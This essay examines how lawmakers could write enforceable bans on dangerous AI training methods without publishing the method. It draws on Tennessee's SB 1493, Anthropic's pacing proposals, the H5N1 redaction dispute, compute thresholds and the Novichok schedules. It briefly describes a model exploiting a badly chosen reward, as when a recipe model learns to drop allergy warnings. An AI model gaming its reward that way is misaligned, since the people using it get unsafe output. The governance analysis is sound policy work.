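# Writing enforceable bans on dangerous AI training methods without publishing the recipe

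## What a training ban has to say, and how saying it can help a builder

A training ban is a legal rule that forbids developers from training an AI model in a particular way. Most AI rules, in force or proposed, govern the finished product, such as who may release a model and what tests must come first. A training ban applies earlier, to the process that gives the model its abilities and tendencies. It suits cases where the finished model would be dangerous even if it were never released.

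Developers can obey a ban on a dangerous training method, and courts can convict under it, only if the text describes the method with some precision. But a precise description also serves as partial instructions for using the method. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from true information becoming known.

### Training runs and training configurations

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what output the model gives for any input. A training run sets these numbers, starting from random values. A computer feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this step a great many times. The developer chooses the training conditions that produce the model's behaviour, rather than writing that behaviour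 line by line.

Those choices make up the training configuration: the data, the objective or reward, the model design, the order of stages and the amount of computation. For example, the editors of a cooking website might want a small model that rewrites family-sized recipes for one person. Its data might be two billion words of general English and 40,000 recipes that the editors have already scaled down. The objective in the early stages is to predict the next word. In the last stage, the model drafts recipes and receives a reward, a numerical score, whenever test cooks find a draft usable. The design has 100 million parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per word, so the general-English stage needs roughly 6 × 100 million × 2 billion, or 1.2 × 10^18 operations. A single data-centre chip can do that in a few hours.

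Now suppose the website changes one entry and bases the reward on brevity instead of the cooks' verdict. The data, design and computing bill stay the same, but the model learns to leave out steps. An outsider who monitored only the chips and electricity use could not tell the two runs apart.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model "depends on how carefully it is trained". In an earlier essay, which Lockwood excerpts, he describes post-training, the later part of a run, as the stage "in which we steer how the model behaves", and concedes that a training environment may push a model towards bad behaviour for reasons that look obvious "only in retrospect". A developer can therefore run a dangerous configuration without knowing it, and would escape a rule that punishes only knowing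 violations.

### The parts of an enforceable ban

A prosecutor needs the text of a ban to do four things. It must define the banned act, so that a developer can tell which runs to avoid. It must identify who is bound, which could be the company, its officers, the engineer who starts the run or the cloud provider that rents out the chips. It must provide a test that an inspector can apply to something visible, such as a log, a data set or the written specification of a reward. It must also set a penalty.

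A Tennessee bill came close to having three of the four. Senate Bill 1493, introduced in December 2025, contained a section headed "Unlawful training of artificial intelligence". According to the text that PPC Land (2026) printed, "it is an offense for a person to knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of several things, including supporting suicide or homicide, giving emotional support through open-ended conversation and acting as a companion. The bill therefore specified a person (anyone), a mental state (knowingly) and an act of sorts. It also set a penalty by making the offence a Class A felony.

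The bill gave inspectors no usable test. Every item on the list describes what a trainer wants or what a finished model does, and none describes data, a reward or a stage of training. An inspector would be unlikely to find an entry for companionship in a chatbot company's logs, because a model picks up a companionable manner from ordinary human conversation. The National Law Review objected that the bill would criminalise core features of virtually every major chatbot, and pointed to a clause against training AI to "simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms".

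The bill tracker FastDemocracy lists SB 1493 as law from May 22, 2026, but legislators had reduced it to an order for a study, due by January 31, 2027. The state commission that has to write the study, TACIR (2026), summarised the original bill as making it a felony to knowingly train an AI "in such a way as might cause" harm. That is a different offence from training an AI *to* do harm, which depends on the trainer's purpose rather than the risk the run created. A drafter who leaves room for both readings has not yet defined the banned act.

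The Tennessee wording, though, gave away almost nothing, because a statute that forbids building a manipulative chatbot doesn't explain how to build one. But a ban that names only the forbidden outcome also leaves an inspector with little to check. Naming the training configuration gives the inspector more to check, but it also gives imitators something to copy.

### What a reader can learn from a prohibition

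A published rule can reveal the method itself, officially confirm that the method works, or show readers where to look. An episode from early nuclear physics shows how these differ. Around 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. It indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the US could constrain dangerous AI, quotes this account from Arvin Quist's history of security classification.

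Imagine that the US government had published a ban instead of relying on the physicists' silence.

- A ban on reactors with graphite of a stated purity and uranium at a stated spacing would have handed over the method.
- A ban on graphite reactors "because they sustain a chain reaction" would have confirmed that the idea works, and so told the German team that its measurement was wrong.
- A ban on measuring neutron absorption in carbon without a licence would have disclosed no result at all, yet it would have pointed the same team back to the measurement it had botched.

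How much harm each leak does depends on who reads it. Uplift is the usual term for how much a piece of information makes the dangerous work faster or less expensive for someone attempting it. A novice gets most of the uplift from the method, but the German physicists already had the skill, so a pointer might have been enough for them. A well-funded AI laboratory is more like the physicists than the novice, and it may be able to follow up a pointer faster than any laboratory of 1940 because AI now does part of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That figure doesn't directly measure the value of a hint in a statute, but it suggests that drafters should not treat pointers as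 harmless.

The graphite story should not be given too much weight, for two reasons. Quist says only that the German programme "might have been significantly different" with the American result. Mark and Scher add that the underlying science had been public for years and that a bomb also required enormous infrastructure, so secrecy about one measurement was never the only barrier. A statute can also be weak evidence that a method works. Legislators sometimes ban things that nobody has managed to build, purely as a precaution, and a reader of such a ban learns about their fears but little about the technology. A narrower ban is stronger evidence. A sudden ban on one unusual combination of data and reward would be hard to explain unless somebody had tried it and disliked the result.

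### Who is asking for power over training

The most detailed recent request for such a power comes from Anthropic, a company it would bind. In an essay on November 30, 2026, Amodei set out five principles for US legislation on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". Under the testing and auditing principle, government could block a training run inside a company as well as a release, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay. Under "pacing the frontier", it would stop models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces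 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei also considered limits on computing power but prefers the thresholds because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggests that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is due, Johnson adds. Parekh calls the result "something close to a license to train".

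The outline is still incomplete as a ban. It would prohibit companies at or near the frontier from training or deploying a model that is too capable for its safeguards, but nobody has yet written the capability threshold. Because that threshold would concern what a model can do, not how the developer made it, the public text can leave out dangerous methods. However, nobody can measure what a model can do until at least some of the training has happened, so an agency that wants to stop a run at the start has to rely on a forecast or examine the training configuration.

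The speed limit comes closer to being enforceable. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better versions of themselves, by making a company wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14, according to The Straits Times. An inspector would need the date training ended and a record of what the model did afterwards. Anthropic's version allows safety and security work during the wait, as Parekh notes in a companion post, so disputes would probably be about which research counts as safety. A rule like this reveals almost nothing, since every competitor already knows that AI can help with AI research.

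Anthropic's policy requests have changed quickly. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for government power to block the *deployment* of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that a draft bill the company circulated in the autumn would have let government block release or use only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that staff were "still working on if or how they can be converted into policy language". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes the remark and attacks the draft as far too weak. Six weeks later, Amodei published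 his five principles, which are still an outline, not statutory text.

Employees of the AI companies had already asked for less. Their open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories want Washington to support joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they ask for mechanisms governments could use later and do not call for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) found the language "notably careful and slightly vague". The letter specifies no act, test or penalty. OpenAI's leaders were hardly more specific when they called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, on the same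 day as Amodei's essay. Parekh found no government role in their proposal.

Legislators have proposed blunter bans. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would ban a result, regardless of how developers reach it. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). In California, two state senators have introduced legislation to slow recursive self-improvement (Focal News, 2026, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills*). The Khanna and California proposals come closer to regulating how AI is built, but "self-improving" covers a very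 wide range of possible configurations.

None of these measures prohibits a named training technique, and as of early December 2026, journalists had not reported any law that does. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closest, but it restricts research by broad category.

If a regulator had the power to block training, as Amodei proposes, it would face the same drafting problem. It would eventually refuse a run because of how the developer meant to train the model, and it would have to give reasons. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that such decisions are not arbitrary or secretive, but the reasons might describe the configuration that the agency hopes nobody else will try. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his preference for federal law as "a floor rather than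 a ceiling". That would make the problem harder, because each state that went further could publish its own description of the same danger.

Governments have faced versions of this conflict before, and four legal models are available. With a restricted annex, the legislature publishes a general rule and an agency puts the details in a document that only approved readers may see. With a restricted standard, the public law requires compliance with a technical specification that its publisher releases only to vetted organisations. With an individual order, an agency writes to a single developer to forbid a particular activity or disclosure, and tells no one else the details. With a born-secret rule, information in a defined field is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it; the US Atomic Energy Act is the standard example.

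## Testing whether the draft text would help anyone

Before choosing among these legal models, an agency has to find out how much its draft would help a builder. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the usual vocabulary. A data hazard comes from specific detail, such as a weapon blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the detail, and merely showing that something is possible can be enough. An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to something already public. The three imaginary graphite bans roughly illustrate these hazards, in that order.

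Reviewers who look only for secrets will miss attention hazards, because every fact in a draft may already be in print. Clumsy concealment can make matters worse, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable and try harder to find it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A statute that visibly omitted the method it bans would invite the same curiosity.

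### The dispute over the bird flu papers

Biologists have already argued in public about whether removing the details makes a dangerous result safe to publish. In 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each submitted a paper on a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that their group had made, which spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those with known infections. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent expert committee, to review both papers before publication.

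In December 2011, on the board's advice, the government made a non-binding request that the authors and journals print the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Board members argued in *Science* that the world could start preparing for such a virus once it knew one was possible, and that spreading the method widely would be irresponsible. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints their article alongside the official statements. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard and tried to remove the data hazard. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the board also feared detailed papers would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely. A published AI training method could likewise attract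 careless imitators as well as malicious ones.

The plan to redact the two papers lasted two months. In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" in this case. Laboratories that monitor flu needed the data urgently, and nobody had a workable way to share it with researchers worldwide while keeping it confidential. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new.

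In March the US board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought Fouchier's data were not "immediately enabling", because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. It also worried that withholding the data would damage international cooperation on flu. The minority judged the data "immediately and directly enabling". It also doubted that publication would help much in the near term, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch such a virus before it spread.

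The reversal doesn't prove that redaction is useless, because by then the researchers had revised their papers and the board had received new unpublished data and a classified briefing. Both sides still wanted a secure way to share sensitive details with people who legitimately needed them.

The Dutch government turned to export law. Its health minister said Fouchier needed an export permit to send detailed information outside the European Union, and another member of the government thought refusing one could block publication of the "recipe", according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. The government saw a permit as the only instrument available, according to slides hosted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). Fouchier first said he would submit the paper without one, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish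 H5N1 study* (2012). He then applied under protest and got the permit in late April 2012.

*Science* published the paper that June. The following year, a court upheld the export licence requirement. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* said the ruling would probably apply to similar future studies. An appeal court annulled the ruling in 2015. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the lower court should never have taken the case, because Erasmus had applied for and received its licence. By then the paper had been in print for three years, and the courts had still not settled whether publishing a scientific article can require an export licence.

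### Reviewing a draft in five steps

The flu reviewers estimated uplift by reading, discussing and voting. An agency could test a draft ban for uplift more directly. The procedure below is a proposal, not established practice.

As a harmless example, suppose the cooking website's brevity reward makes models drop allergy warnings, and an agency drafts this clause: "No one may train a recipe model with a reward that rises as the recipe gets shorter."

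1. List every technical fact that the draft states or implies. The recipe clause states that the reward depends on length. It implies that somebody has seen this go wrong, and that the trouble lies in the reward and not in the data or the size of the model.
2. Find out which of those facts are public, and what they add up to. It is common knowledge among developers that models exploit badly chosen rewards, but the link to allergy warnings may be new. Public facts can also be sensitive in combination, as the US government argued in the *Progressive* case of 1979 over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.
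3. Ask experts who have not seen the secret file to reconstruct the method from the draft.
4. Estimate the uplift separately for a novice, a skilled team and a rival laboratory.
5. Record the decision, with the reasons, any dissent and a date for the next review.

The reconstruction test needs a comparison group. Suppose ten teams receive the recipe clause and the public literature, while ten others receive the literature and learn only that the rule concerns recipe models. Each team writes down the training configuration it would try, and an assessor who has read the secret file marks the answers. If six teams with the clause identify the right reward and only one team without it does, the clause probably explains most of the difference. If six in each group succeed, teams can work out the method without the clause, so cutting it would protect little.

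The WHO meeting had no such control. The participants who thought a scientist could fill the gaps had read the full papers, and missing details seem easier to work out when you already know them.

The assessor must not tell the teams their marks, because confirming a correct guess would reveal the secret. Some teams should use strong AI models, as a rival laboratory would, but on computers the agency controls. The teams' notes will need the same protection as the file. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. A similar scheme could keep the teams away from the file and from one another.

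The agency could state uplift as the number of months the draft text saves a reader. In the recipe case, the clause might save a novice no time, because a novice cannot train the model anyway. It might cut a skilled team's search from twelve months to six, and a rival laboratory's from four months to one. An average across the three would hide the result for the reader who matters most. The agency should also decide how much uplift it will accept before it sees the results, for example three months saved for a skilled team. The flu board had no such limit, and its members disagreed about what counted as "enabling".

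The agency would need a full record for its files and a shorter one for the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful model. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

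In that case, some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without giving away their contents, so even a list of omissions can reveal what was removed. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the material from competitors, whether or not that served the public. An agency should therefore consult developers about what is too dangerous to publish, but make the decision itself.

### How long the secret would last

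Secrecy is less useful when other developers are close to finding the method themselves. According to the account Mark and Scher quote, the wartime carbon measurement remained worth keeping secret because German scientists got their own measurement wrong. The flu experiments used well-known techniques, so redacting the details might not have kept the methods secret for long. Bostrom suggests that a country may be unable to hide weapons technology more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's. If the same is true of AI, several laboratories may be able to find a method this year that only one could have found last year.

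AI is probably shortening that interval. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for outsiders to track how much AI research is done by AI itself. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share had been below 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 sampled tasks, and Claude models rated Claude's contribution to them.

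METR, an outside group, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this figure is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other laboratories' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

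If a rival laboratory would have needed 24 months to find a method at the old pace, it would need about 22 months at 1.1 times that pace, 12 at twice the pace, and about 8 at 2.9 times. If four laboratories search independently, and each is equally likely to succeed in any month, the average wait for the first success is a quarter as long, or 6 months at the old pace and 3 at twice the pace.

These figures may understate how long secrets last. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, which differ from stumbling on one unusual configuration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI models went from reproducing published results about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. But that test supplies the original code and data, while a reader of a statute would have only a sentence to start from. A laboratory might also find the method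 without noticing that it is dangerous. The same uncertainty applies to the weaknesses in cryptography that AI companies found, and kept restricted, in late 2026.

An agency can address some of this by repeating the reconstruction test every few months. Once teams without the draft do as well as teams with it, keeping the method secret protects little. The agency must still consider whether an official ban would confirm which of the teams' guesses was right.

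### When clear wording is worth the leak

Clear wording can leak the dangerous method, but it also leads more developers to obey the ban. In an illustrative case, ten careless developers are about to use a dangerous configuration because they don't realise what it does. Clear text stops eight of them, compared with five for vague text, but it also enables one extra run by a reckless developer who knows the danger and goes ahead.

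If a careless run causes 1 unit of harm, the reckless run causes *h* units. With clear text, two careless runs and the reckless run go ahead, for a total harm of 2 + *h*. With vague text, five careless runs go ahead, for a total of 5. Clear text is therefore better if the reckless run is less than three times as harmful as a careless one.

More generally, the break-even value of *h* is the number of additional careless runs that clear text stops, divided by the expected number of extra reckless runs. It moves a good deal with the assumptions:

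| Assumption | Careless runs stopped by clear text | Careless runs stopped by vague text | Expected extra reckless runs | Break-even *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Vague text works almost as well | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Vague text barely works | 8 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Clear text enables three reckless runs | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Two-in-three chance that the reckless developer finds the method anyway | 8 | 5 | 1/3 | 9 |
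| Ten times as many careless developers | 80 | 50 | 1 | 30 |

The case for clear text is stronger when reckless developers are likely to rediscover the method themselves, because they then learn less from publication. It is also stronger when there are many careless developers, but only if the number of reckless developers doesn't grow as fast. If there are ten times as many of both, the break-even value returns to 3.

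An agency could estimate the stopping figures by giving each version of a harmless rule, such as the recipe clause, to developers' compliance staff and counting how many sample training plans they sort correctly. The reconstruction test would help estimate the number of extra reckless runs. The harm ratio is much harder to measure, and rare disasters can dominate it. Suppose a reckless run is usually no worse than a careless one but has a 1% chance of being 1,000 times as harmful. Its expected harm is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 times that of a careless run. Vague text then has the lower expected harm, even though clear text would turn out better 99 times in 100. With these numbers, clear text would have the lower expected harm only if its chance of enabling the reckless run were below about 27%.

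## Choosing what the public text names

Once an agency knows how much its draft gives away, it can change the wording. A public ban can name the result it is meant to prevent, a measurable stand-in for the danger, a family of methods or the technique itself. The cooking website's brevity reward, which makes a model drop allergy warnings, could appear in any of these forms:

| What the text names | Recipe version | What a reader learns | What it catches and misses | How a developer gets round it |
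|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result or purpose | No one may train a recipe model in order to leave out allergy warnings, or in a way likely to have that effect | What the agency fears | Covers every cause, but an inspector may have to wait for the finished model | Deny the purpose, or say that nobody could have foreseen the effect |
| Proxy threshold | No one may use more than 10^18 operations to train a recipe model without a permit | Almost nothing | Covers the website's safe run as well as its dangerous one, and misses small dangerous runs | Train a smaller or more efficient model |
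| Class definition | No one may train a recipe model with a reward based on the form of the text | The trouble lies in rewards for form | Covers brevity along with harmless rewards, such as one for tidy layout, and misses bad data | Find a configuration just outside the class |
| Technique | No one may train a recipe model with a reward that rises as the recipe gets shorter | The cause | Covers that reward and nothing else | Change one feature |

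Lawmakers have used all four kinds of wording for dangerous technology, though mostly to regulate products, reports and exports instead of training.

### Naming the result or the purpose

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The EU's ban on them took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the AI Act, forbids anyone to market, put into service or use a system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is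 higher.

A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. Even without that purpose, the provider breaks the ban if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

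Training counts only as evidence under this test, because the prohibited acts all happen after training. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (compromise text, May 2026) explains that the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capabilities. A company that trained such a model but never used or supplied it would not have broken the rule.

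A training ban could apply the same test earlier, by prohibiting anyone from starting a run whose configuration makes the dangerous result reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. That wording reveals nothing about the method. However, what a developer can foresee depends on what it knows. Everyone knows that an image model can produce nudes, but if an agency discovers a dangerous configuration and keeps it secret, a developer who uses the same configuration by chance can truthfully say that it didn't foresee the result. The foreseeability test is therefore weakest for the methods the agency has most reason to hide, unless the agency warns developers privately.

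The Council's text also lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. A list of defences helps a builder less than a list of causes would, but a builder can still infer some causes from it, since cleaning the data helps only if the data is part of the problem. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the legal standard can rise without a new vote. Companies don't yet have final guidance on what this standard means. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, five weeks after the ban began.

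The UK has come closer to banning the training itself. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on April 29, makes it an offence to "make or adapt" a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service. The word "adapt" matters most for AI, because it covers offenders who further train an ordinary image model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and a director who consents to a company's offence commits it too.

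On July 28, 2026, the official text still marked the offence as "prospective", meaning it was not in force. Ministers set the start date by regulation. The Act contains separate offences for tools that make fake intimate images of people, and the Home Office gives police guidance on them in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

The British offence depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted the model. People charged with possessing or supplying a model have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The Act doesn't give this defence to people charged with making or adapting one, presumably because purpose is already part of that offence. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models other people misuse. Unlike the EU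 test, which can catch a careless provider, the British offence is aimed at people who want the prohibited result.

That limits its value as a template for other training bans, because a developer who ends up with an uncontrollable AI model probably wanted a useful one.

The British Act does not describe how to adapt a model, but the factsheet does in general terms, because the government had to explain why it wanted the law. Offenders already knew the method, so this disclosure hardly matters, but disclosing a secret method could matter a great deal. An agency that removes every hint from a statute could still reveal the method in a factsheet, a press briefing or a minister's speech, so it should test those too.

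### Counting computation

A proxy threshold covers every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose or method, on the theory that larger runs tend to produce more capable models. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that trained models using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

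California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models.

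These laws all allow a run above the threshold, but they give the developer duties such as reporting to government, testing the model or publishing a safety plan. A counting error might therefore create some unnecessary paperwork for a company, but under a ban it could determine whether the company had committed a crime.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways developers can make the count.

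- **From the hardware:** multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One image model in the guidelines used 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds, on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that makes about 1.1 × 10^23 operations.
- **From the model:** use the six-operations rule from the recipe example, but count tokens, which are words and word fragments, instead of words. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations. One with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23.

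Under the guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. The 600-million-parameter model exceeds that threshold, but the much larger one does not.

Deciding which operations belong in the total takes more judgment. For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including later rounds of training and the generation of private synthetic data. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation behind all 100. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, the company may also leave out the computation that trained the parent. The smaller model can thus gain some of the parent's ability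 without the parent's training counting toward its total.

The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the systemic-risk threshold. That tolerance makes sense for a reporting duty, especially because companies often have to estimate before training ends. A criminal ban would need a safety margin below the threshold, and inspectors would need their own way to measure computation.

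As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so more of those models fall below a fixed threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, developers can match the performance of a 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations after about 27 months, or 17 to 47 months across the plausible range. If AI doubled the pace of these gains, the 27 months would shrink to about 13.

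An agency could keep lowering the compute threshold, but that would catch many more ordinary developers. By about July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A permit system at that level would have covered hundreds of models, most of them presumably harmless.

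Thresholds also often miss small changes to large models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold would be 10^25 operations. A dangerous change might need far less, and the cooking website's switch to a brevity reward needed no extra computation.

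The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions to the threshold. A chess model isn't general-purpose however much computation it used, but an unusually capable model below the threshold can be. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and a provider can contest its classification. A training ban could similarly use a threshold to decide who must show their plans to the agency, but it would be a poor way to decide who is guilty.

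Readers learn almost nothing about dangerous methods from a bare number, which is the main reason to use one here. They learn somewhat more from a number tied to a type of data. The 2023 order set a lower figure for biological data, so any reader could infer which small models worried the US government. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, though it probably surprised few people in the field.

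### Defining a class

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Because it names no chemical, it covers all toxic ones, including those that nobody has invented yet.

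The convention also has schedules, which are lists of individual chemicals and families of chemicals. The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check, but they do not define what counts as a weapon.

For two decades the schedules left out Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, helped to expose it in 1992 and published what he said were the agents' structures in a 2008 memoir. Governments still avoided the subject. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later released, the US State Department told diplomats not to bring up the book and to claim to be unfamiliar with it if anyone else did. In 2013, scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, said they had too little information to comment on whether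 Novichoks existed. One likely reason for the reluctance was that an official listing would confirm Mirzayanov's account and point other states or terrorists towards the agents.

Novichoks were illegal weapons all along because the general purpose criterion covered them. But leaving them off the schedules weakened verification, since governments did not have to declare them as scheduled chemicals and inspectors had no entry to check against.

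In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. After that, pretending that the agents might not exist protected very little. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and Russia made a proposal of its own. In November 2019, the convention's members adopted additions from both proposals, the first changes to the schedules since the convention began. The changes took effect in June 2020. Several of the new entries cover a whole family by its shared structure instead of listing every member.

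A rule that lists a whole family of chemicals can still miss a similar one. The new listings had been in effect for only months when the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020. The OPCW found traces of a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the schedules. Using it as a weapon was still illegal under the broader general purpose criterion.

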